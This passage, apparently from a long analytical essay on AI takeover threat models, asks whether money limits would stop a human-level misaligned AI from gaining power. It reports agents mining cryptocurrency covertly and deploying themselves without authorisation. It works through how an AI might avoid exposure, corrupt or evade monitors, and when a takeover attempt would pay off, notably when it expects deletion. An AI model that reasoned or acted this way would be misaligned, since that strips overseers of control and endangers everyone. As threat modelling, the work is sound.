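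Identity checks also let some well-known offenders through. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that a Russian who laundered cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons programme had an account at the large exchange HTX. Accounts at Coinbase, an American exchange, sent more than $700,000 to a cryptocurrency address that the US Treasury had linked to a money launderer for Mexico's Sinaloa cartel.

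These figures may be a poor guide to an AI's chances. An AI that earned its money legally would give banks no crime to detect, at least until it spent the money on something forbidden. On the other hand, American institutions file more than four million suspicious-activity reports a year, far more than human investigators can study closely. Human-level AI systems working for the police could read every one and look for connections.

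The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows how little detection can achieve by itself. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion. Bybit noticed almost immediately, and within a week the FBI had publicly blamed North Korea. Anyone could watch the stolen coins move, because most cryptocurrencies record every transaction on a public ledger called a blockchain. Nearly a year and a half later, Bybit (2026) announced that it had recovered $48.4 million and that exchanges and other firms had frozen about $30.5 million more, which together made up only about 5% of its loss. By then, German authorities had also shut down an exchange that allegedly helped launder the proceeds of such thefts, and Bybit had sued North Korea and won a court order freezing the stolen assets it could identify.

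A much larger theft led to a faster response. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.36 billion from Binance, another exchange, and the FBI again blamed North Koreans. Two weeks later, other platforms had frozen $2.7 billion, and the Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of it, according to *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). By 23 November, the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (US Department of Justice, 2026).

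| | Bybit | Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | $1.5 billion | $6.36 billion |
| Frozen, seized or returned | $79 million | over $2.9 billion |
| Share of the total | 5% | 46% |
| Time since the theft | about 17 months | 25 days |

Victims wait much longer to get their money back. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) described a $28 million recovery, reported on 2 December, as the first major one. But a thief can't spend money once it is frozen, so the 46% is the more relevant figure for an AI that wanted to spend what it had stolen.

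North Korea also has advantages that an AI would lack. It is a state with its own territory, and the people who run its hacking programme don't have to worry about arrest while they stay there. It can also survive public exposure. Exposure alone could be a disaster for an AI that depended on rented servers and nervous people acting as its fronts, even if it kept most of the money.

### How the risk of exposure adds up

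An AI that spent a fortune would have to make many purchases, and each would give somebody a chance to discover it. Suppose it spends $10 billion in 1,000 deals of $10 million, and each deal has an independent chance q of exposing the whole operation. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)^1,000.

If q, the chance that a single deal exposes the AI, is 0.5%, the chance of exposure over all 1,000 deals is 99.3%. The AI would more likely than not be exposed by its 139th deal, after spending only $1.4 billion. If q is 0.01%, the chance of exposure over all 1,000 deals is only 9.5%.

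| Chance of exposure per deal | After 100 deals | After 1,000 deals | After 10,000 deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The low recovery rates for criminal money are weak evidence for the bottom row, because they measure how much money the authorities take, and many criminals whose money is never found still go to prison. An operation can also move from one row to another as its purchases become more unusual, since buying an arms factory attracts more attention than renting servers.

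Independence is a strong assumption, because the same things could affect many deals at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the authorities are watching closely, in which case each deal has a 0.99% chance of exposing the AI. Otherwise each has a 0.01% chance. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of exposure over 1,000 deals is now

0.5 × 99.995% + 0.5 × 9.5% ≈ 55%.

The AI's risk of being caught has fallen from near certainty to little more than 50%, because its deals now tend to succeed or fail together. If a company's checks miss one unauthorised trade, they may well miss the next thousand. Something similar happened at the Japanese company Sumitomo, where the copper trader Yasuo Hamanaka made unauthorised trades for about ten years before his employer discovered them in 1996.

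Each deal can also make the others more dangerous, because it leaves records and adds people who know something. An investigator who finds one strange payment may be able to connect it to others. If the first deal had a 0.01% chance of exposing the AI, and that chance rose by only 0.001 percentage points with each further deal, the overall chance of exposure across 1,000 deals would be back above 99%.

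The calculation also omits cases where discovery is partial or doesn't stop the AI. Police might uncover one front without realising that an AI was behind it, or suspect the AI for months without being able to stop it. Bybit discovered the theft of its funds almost at once and still lost most of the money. A better estimate would multiply the chance of discovery by the chance that somebody then acts in time, which depends on how quickly banks, exchanges and governments work together.

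### AI agents that hold cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency might let an AI avoid some of these checks, because an AI can hold coins without a bank account. Whoever has the secret key to a wallet controls its coins, and the blockchain doesn't record whether the holder is a person or a program. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes several AI agents that already have wallets. One, called Terminal of Truths, promoted a joke cryptocurrency until its own holding was worth more than $1 million.

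Other agents have been less successful. Lobstar Wilde meant to tip somebody $100 and accidentally sent tokens worth $450,000. AIxbt lost about $100,000 of ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, when an attacker slipped it a malicious command. These cases show that software can hold and spend money, but can also lose large sums quickly, and nobody can reverse a mistaken payment on a blockchain.

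In a more worrying case, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba were developing an agent that, without instructions, opened hidden network connections and used them to mine cryptocurrency (earning coins by doing calculations for the currency's network). Marino and Juels argue that developers should count access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, because an AI can use it to acquire other resources.

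They also discuss smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that pay out automatically when certain conditions hold. Two parties who don't trust each other can use one without needing a court, and most can't be changed once they are running. This could make an AI's promises to the people it hires more credible. But the program has to be able to check whether someone has done what they promised, and it can verify that a digital file has arrived much more easily than it can tell whether an officer will stay loyal.

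Stablecoins are cryptocurrency tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The companies that issue the largest ones can block any wallet that holds them. During the Binance theft, Tether froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the hackers had taken most of the money, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The two freezes covered about 28% of everything stolen.

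Bitcoin and ether have no issuer who could do the same. Two days after the theft, the hackers still had about $2.4 billion in those two currencies, Novaknown reported, citing the tracing company TRM Labs. Most of the money stolen from Bybit was also in ether, which may help explain why so little of it was recovered.

An AI that kept its savings in stablecoins would therefore depend on companies that cooperate with the police. Nobody could freeze bitcoin held in the AI's own wallet, but its value could fall sharply, and selling billions of dollars' worth would push the price down further. The AI would also have trouble spending bitcoin on anything large. Marino and Juels note that governments have the most control where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods, but acknowledge that this control is imperfect. Someone selling a data centre would probably want dollars in a bank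 account, and the bank would want to know where they came from.

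## Whether the ceilings stop a human-level AI

If a rich AI would struggle to buy advanced chips, weapons, loyal supporters and public acceptance, someone might conclude that it could never take over. As an argument, this has three premises:

1. Decisive power requires a great deal of computing power and military force, supporters who stay loyal in a crisis, and enough public acceptance to govern.
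2. Money cannot supply all of these in the quantity and time required.
3. A human-level AI has no other way to get them.

If the first two premises are true, wealth alone would not give the AI decisive power. But the AI might combine its money with hacking, persuasion or help from a government, so the conclusion that it would fail also depends on the third premise.

### Which limits apply to which goal

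The limits matter much more for some goals than for others.

| Limit | Foothold | Influence like that of a large company or small state | Decisive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | No obstacle, since small lots are for sale | A delay, since large blocks go to customers whom sellers know | A ceiling for years, if the AI must match its rivals |
| Weapons held by states | Irrelevant | Irrelevant to a company, but a small state would want some | A ceiling, unless a state helps |
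| Loyalty in a crisis | A few fronts must keep quiet | Ordinary employees are enough until prosecutors arrive | A ceiling while armies consist of people |
| Legitimacy | Irrelevant | The AI needs a lawful owner whom officials accept | Inessential for seizing power, but expensive to rule without |
| Rising prices and scrutiny | Slight | Serious, since large deals invite questions | Severe |

None of these ceilings is low enough to stop an AI from gaining a foothold. The weak point would be the person acting as its front, but the AI could use several people who had never heard of one another. It might not need money either. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in 2026 that agents at four AI companies could start small unauthorised deployments of themselves, a finding discussed by the podcaster Robert Wiblin.

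Money works well for the middle goal, because companies routinely turn it into staff, computers and political access. But a company large enough to serve that goal has auditors, bankers and journalists asking who owns it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that acquiring resources can provoke responses that make those resources less valuable. This seems most likely once an AI is too big to overlook but still too weak to defend itself.

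### Catching up with richer rivals

More chips and robots will probably be for sale in a few years than today, so a patient AI might wait. But its rivals would be growing too. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, imagine an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, 10,000 times less than the fund has. If the employee's money doubles relative to the fund's every year, catching up takes

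log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 years.

The smaller side catches up in ln G ÷ ln g years, where G is the starting ratio of the larger side to the smaller and g is the factor by which that ratio shrinks each year.

| Relative growth each year (g) | Starting 10,000 times behind | Starting 100 times behind | Starting 10 times behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.048 (returns of 10% against 5%) | 198 years | 99 years | 50 years |
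| 1.5 | 23 years | 11 years | 5.7 years |
| 2 | 13 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 4 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |

Hoagy, a commenter on the post, compared annual rates of 10% and 5% and calculated 189 years by treating the difference as exactly 5% a year. Hoagy also noted that a fund can grow much faster by taking in new money from investors, as BlackRock did. An AI might do the same through a front that runs a successful investment company, although investors would want to know something about the company.

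Doubling in size relative to a growing rival is much harder than simply doubling in size. If a leading developer's computing power triples every year, roughly as the world's stock of AI chips has, an AI would have to increase its own sixfold in a year to double its relative size. It could save money by breaking the law, and it would avoid the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI system safe and obedient. But it would have to pay fronts, split up its purchases and do without the largest contracts. These costs could easily outweigh the savings, and then the AI would fall further behind each year.

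Waiting therefore helps an AI that needs a fixed amount of something, such as enough chips for 100,000 copies, but probably hurts one that needs to overpower its rivals. The main exception is that other people might build what the AI needs, such as a robot army it could later take over.

A weak AI that expected to fall behind newer models might also gamble on a poor plan, because its chances would be even worse next year. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects people to shut it down, so each side may have a reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate. *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate, which those with no reasonable chance of taking over might accept because they may lack better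 options.

### What an escaped AI's knowledge is worth

Xu and Shulman raised the 13-year figure in order to answer it. An employee who knows the hedge fund's secret trading strategies leaves with much more than $100 million, perhaps closer to 10% of the fund's value than 0.01%. The fund then has about ten times as much as the employee, who catches up in 3.3 years at the same relative growth. Similarly, an escaped AI has its own weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, and a large part of the developer's expected revenue depends on them.

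They estimate what a competing company might pay for them. Suppose that training the AI cost $1 trillion, that a monopoly on such a model is worth one to three times as much, that competition halves the profits, and that the buyer expects 10 to 50% of the market. The lowest value is

$1 trillion × 0.5 × 0.1 = $50 billion.

They put the highest at $1.5 trillion, although multiplying their upper assumptions gives $750 billion. Another commenter, Ben Pace, objected that a second seller can cut profits by far more than half, because the two can keep undercutting each other. Xu agreed that in theory competition would push the price towards the cost of running one more copy, which is very low for software. The buyer would also be handling stolen property, and the weights would lose value whenever someone released a better model.

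Even if the estimate is right, it mostly shows that the AI could be very rich, which the ceiling argument already allows for. Selling the weights to a company for $500 billion wouldn't make anyone more willing to sell the AI missiles. The knowledge matters more if the AI can trade it directly for something it couldn't buy. A government that wouldn't protect the AI's servers for $10 billion might do so in exchange for a model as good as its enemy's.

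### Whether resources are the right measure

Some readers of Xu and Shulman's post rejected comparing resources at all, and their objection also casts doubt on the premise that decisive power requires so many inputs. Donald Hobson argued that a takeover might depend on being first to invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which might take only insight and ordinary laboratory equipment. He also thought an AI might not need its own nuclear weapons if it could get military commanders to use theirs as it wished by sending them a carefully written message.

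Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, pointed to Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who conquered far larger populations with small forces. He thought one such conqueror might have been lucky, but three from the same small part of the world in the same generation were too many for a coincidence. An escaped AI could have advantages at least as great. For example, if its former developer still depended on another copy of it, that copy could refuse to work or quietly undermine the developer's plans.

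The conquistadors are good evidence that wealth and numbers don't settle every conflict. But Cortés depended on many thousands of local allies and on smallpox, a disease new to his opponents that killed a large part of their population. Hobson's examples also seem to require abilities well beyond human level. Many skilled people have access to a laboratory, and none of them has built self-replicating nanotechnology.

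### AI labour and the price of talent

The blogger L Rudolf L argues that money will soon buy much more than it does now. Talent is hard to buy today because talented people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise, and often more attached to their work than to a salary. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money than SpaceX for most of its history, but SpaceX still achieved far more. The Wright brothers, who owned a bicycle shop, similarly beat the well-funded Samuel Langley to powered flight.

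AI workers would remove most of this difficulty. Once one AI system proves to be an excellent researcher, anyone with enough chips can run a thousand copies, and the copies won't leave to pursue their own ideas. Rudolf concludes that money will become much more effective at getting results, while ordinary people, who get most of their influence from their work, will lose power.

This is a strong objection to any claim that money can never buy talent. But a human-level AI already has the talent, since it can copy itself. It still needs chips to run the copies, and hiring a thousand brilliant engineers doesn't get a general to change sides. Rudolf's argument also suggests that an escaped AI starting with a few rented servers would be at a disadvantage. He expects people who already own a lot of capital, including factories and data centres, to gain a lasting advantage over newcomers, because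 everyone with money could hire the same AI researchers.

He is less certain about armies. If AI systems did soldiers' work, a coup would require fewer people to cooperate, but commanders could also control those systems more tightly than they control soldiers, so he doesn't know whether coups would become easier overall. He also says that someone with cheap drones and new tactics might defeat an established army.

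### Making things instead of buying them

An AI that couldn't buy something might try to make it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) suggests that a highly intelligent AI could research robotics, nanomachines and chip manufacturing to rebuild the infrastructure it would need after a takeover. A human-level AI could do some engineering, and a workshop could assemble drones from parts anyone can buy.

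Manufacturing often moves the problem to an earlier stage of the supply chain. An AI that wanted its own chip factory would still need a printing machine from ASML, and ASML would want to know who the customer was. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that intelligence can't remove the need to test physical inventions. It also argues that a fast catastrophe requires six conditions, which don't all hold if the AI has to wait for slow physical experiments. Making things would therefore suit an AI with years to spare better than one that expected to be discovered within months.

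### Theft and sabotage

An AI that steals computing capacity by hacking into a data centre doesn't need a willing seller, and it doesn't have to explain who it is, join a queue or pay the market price. However, the owner may notice that the chips are busy and cut the power, so stolen capacity is less reliable than rented capacity. Hacking into many small computers would be harder to reverse, but the slow connections between them would make them less useful for training.

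Control of an existing weapon would be far more valuable to an AI than stolen computing power. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries* distinguishes slow physical innovation from two faster routes. In the first, which it calls a "disaster waiting to happen", a system that can cause a catastrophe already exists and is protected only by a narrow authorisation check. In the second, everything the AI needs to control is digital, so it can learn and act at computer speed. Neither route requires a large fortune, and a password stolen from the right person could be worth more to the AI than $100 billion.

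An AI could also do great harm without owning anything. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* treats sabotage as a major danger from AI at about the level assumed here. Sabotage wouldn't by itself give the AI decisive power, but it could weaken the people and systems that might stop it.

Writers of fiction about escaped AIs have mostly relied on such methods. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares four scenarios. In one, the AI raises money for computing power through a cryptocurrency scheme, then takes over a billion devices by exploiting a software flaw. In another, it uses engineered diseases and help from criminal groups and cults. Rogue AIs matter much less in the scenario where computing power is scarce and people are better prepared. None of the writers in this small sample imagined the AI simply buying control of the world, though stories aren't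 evidence about what would work.

### Help from people who already have power

A host government could get an AI past several of the ceilings at once, and might do so for free if its leader wanted the AI's help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that an AI-driven takeover is surely easier when AIs assist willing humans who already have considerable power. A president already has an army that is used to obeying him and citizens who may think he has a right to rule. An AI would find it very hard to buy that obedience or legitimacy.

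For the same reason, the president might end up in charge instead of the AI. A human takeover with AI assistance would be a disaster for everyone else, but it would give a misaligned AI decisive power only if the AI could later control or replace its partner. The AI could try to make itself indispensable first. *AI Emergency Preparedness* also considers AI systems that work with hostile states or terrorist groups and make a war between great powers much more likely. Such a war could weaken the AI's opponents, but it could also destroy the data centres and power stations the AI needs.

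### Control of AI systems already in use

An AI that companies and armies had already installed would start inside the institutions that an escaped AI would have to defeat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer control important decisions. Passive loss of control can happen without the AI buying anything, and perhaps without it having a plan. *AI Emergency Preparedness* similarly describes AI systems gradually spreading through the economy until they have acquired vast resources.

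Organisations can use some AI systems to monitor others, but this becomes less reliable if the monitors may be misaligned too. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a population of AI systems that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned systems leave a share x of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything. When no monitors are misaligned, they detect a misaligned system with probability q and confiscate a fraction σ of what it has. Detection then becomes less likely in proportion to the share of misaligned systems. If σq is greater than x, the misaligned systems die out as long as their share of the population stays below

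1 − x ÷ (σq),

but take over if it rises above that point.

If x is 0.2, σ is 0.8 and q is 0.5, the tipping point is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 50%, so the monitors can cope with a fairly large minority of misaligned systems. If better concealment reduces q to 0.3, the tipping point falls to 17%. The real numbers are unknown, but the model shows why Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. An AI trying to get past the monitors would benefit more from sharing their goals or corrupting their training than from having money to offer them.

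The premise that a human-level AI can get what it needs only by spending money looks weak. Making things usually takes money, but theft, an alliance with a powerful person and control of installed systems may take very little. If the premise is false, a firm ceiling on what money can buy may leave much of the overall danger in place. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would give and the lower barriers to making dangerous technology, whether or not an AI escapes control. Limits on a rogue AI's spending would do little to stop people from using an obedient AI to design a weapon.

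### Whether an AI would do better by staying lawful

An AI that could take over might still decide against it. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argues that even an AI that doesn't share human values may do better by getting rich within a system of trade and law. War wastes resources and can fail. Others may discover the plan early, especially if it needs many allies. If humans are weak enough to defeat easily, they also pose little threat, so the AI gains less by defeating them.

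Barnett also doubts that any single AI, or any united group of AIs, would be able to take over. Wealth, military power and business revenue are all unevenly distributed, but one party rarely has more than 80% of the total. AIs from different companies would compete with one another, and he sees no strong reason to assume that even copies of the same model would always cooperate. In an early outline of this argument, he put the chance of a catastrophic takeover within 50 years at perhaps 10%.

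The ceilings strengthen Barnett's argument. If the first $10 billion can buy an AI many things it wants and the next $100 billion brings it no closer to ruling the world, it has good reason to enjoy its wealth and leave governments alone. But Barnett imagines AIs that can legally own property, while an AI today has to keep its fortune in other people's names. Like Salib and Goldstein, he suggests giving AIs legal rights so that they have less reason to revolt.

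*Against Coercion* (2026) also argues that an AI whose existence was legally and physically secure would find a violent takeover inefficient. It raises the objection that such an AI might use its new freedom to prepare quietly for a takeover, and answers that other superintelligent AIs could enforce the rules at the same speed. That would help only if the enforcers were themselves trustworthy.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives a more formal model of the choice between trading and stealing. In the basic model, a misaligned AI prefers successful theft to trade but prefers trade to punishment. It trades if people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by allowing it. This fits an AI below the ceilings quite well, provided that the authorities can find it. Thompson argues that an AI too strong to punish may still leave people enough to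 stay productive, as a sensible dictator taxes his subjects instead of taking everything they have. That would be better than extinction, but the AI would already have taken control.

Mohseni is more pessimistic about trade. He models when an AI that cares nothing for people would leave them as well off as they were before AI. The AI would do so only if the share of its potential output that it would lose without human help, plus any further losses people could impose on it, exceeds the share of resources that people need. Under Mohseni's formula, if AI made resources five times as productive in human hands, people would need a fifth of them. An AI that would lose 30% of its potential output without people could have a reason to leave them that much. If it would lose only 10%, people would need to be able to impose losses of more than another 10%.

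The things an AI can't buy elsewhere or make for itself therefore give people bargaining power. But Mohseni finds that only those who control a chokepoint benefit. If several groups can supply the same thing, the AI can play them off against each other, and each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. So an AI seeking power may still get what it needs when most suppliers refuse, as long as one is willing to sell.

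### When takeover is not easy

Carlsmith argues in a later essay that much of the classic literature on AI risk describes a superintelligent AI that could take over the world very easily, in many different ways. Such an AI hardly has to consider failure. If it objects to one method, such as killing people, it can probably find another that it objects to less. Even a slight preference for ruling the world could then be enough for it to try. If success is doubtful, the AI's decision depends much more on its alternatives and how much it would mind losing.

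His framework can be put as a simple formula. Let p be the chance of success, A the value of the power gained, I the AI's dislike of the steps needed to get it, F its dislike of a failed attempt, and S the value of its best alternative. An attempt is worthwhile for the AI if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S, which means p > (S + F) ÷ (A − I + F).

The table sets A at 100 and I at 10 and varies the rest. The numbers are invented.

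| Situation of the AI | S | F | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a tolerable alternative and fears failure | 20 | 30 | 42% |
| It can lawfully get most of what it wants | 70 | 30 | 83% |
| It expects its developer to delete it soon | 2 | 2 | 4% |

Barnett's rich, law-abiding AI is in the second row, so even a good plan might not tempt it. An escaped AI hiding from the police could be much closer to the third row. If a limit on what money can buy cut p from 90% to 50%, that might deter the law-abiding AI, but the escaped AI would still try.

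The AI would also compare its possible plans and choose the best one. If it had a 2% chance of taking over by spending money and a 30% chance by seizing control of military robots, making the financial plan impossible would hardly change its decision. Carlsmith recommends working on both an AI's options and its motives, just as societies make theft difficult and teach children that it is wrong.

He thinks it is disturbingly plausible, but far from certain, that the first superintelligent AI could take over alone if progress were extremely fast. Slightly weaker AIs would already be at work, some of them improving security. He worries more about relying on those AIs as guards, since they could cooperate with the AI they were guarding against or go rogue on their own.

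### AI that is above human level at some things

The ceiling argument is about a human-level AI, but real systems in late 2026 didn't fit that description well. They were far ahead of the best people in parts of mathematics and in finding flaws in software, and they out-argued champion debaters in text conversations. Yet AI agents had also given away large sums of money by mistake, and robots were still poor substitutes for infantry. Calling these systems human-level on average hides the differences that matter most for a power grab.

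Getting past each limit takes particular skills. An AI that was an ordinary investor but an extraordinary hacker might get past the limits on chips and weapons by theft, yet be no better at winning officers' loyalty. An exceptionally persuasive AI might be able to win their loyalty but not to steal chips or weapons. The premise that a human-level AI has no way around the ceilings could therefore be false if the AI had a single superhuman ability, even if it was mediocre at everything else.

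An AI's weaknesses also affect how dangerous it is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that an AI would need a range of advanced capabilities to bring about a loss of control, including deception and the ability to maintain copies of itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites a similar view from Anthony Aguirre, that the danger lies in the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An AI that was brilliant at hacking but lost track of its plan after two days would be much less dangerous than its best test results suggested.

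Money can make up for some of these weaknesses. An AI with no body can hire people to move equipment, and one with poor business judgement can pay a good manager. Wealth may therefore be more useful to an AI with uneven abilities than to one equally good at everything. A few employees could supply the skills it lacked, although they could also report the AI.

Defenders would have AI with the same uneven abilities, and often newer models. Software that finds security flaws can help a bank repair its systems before a thief gets in, if the bank acts quickly. Carlsmith is also unsure how much of an advantage true superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast copies of an AI that is only somewhat better than people.

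The assumption that the AI stays at human level also becomes less realistic over a long period. An AI that needed 13 years to catch up with its richer rivals would probably face far more capable systems well before then. If it improved enough to compete with them, it would no longer be human-level, and the ceilings might not apply to it.
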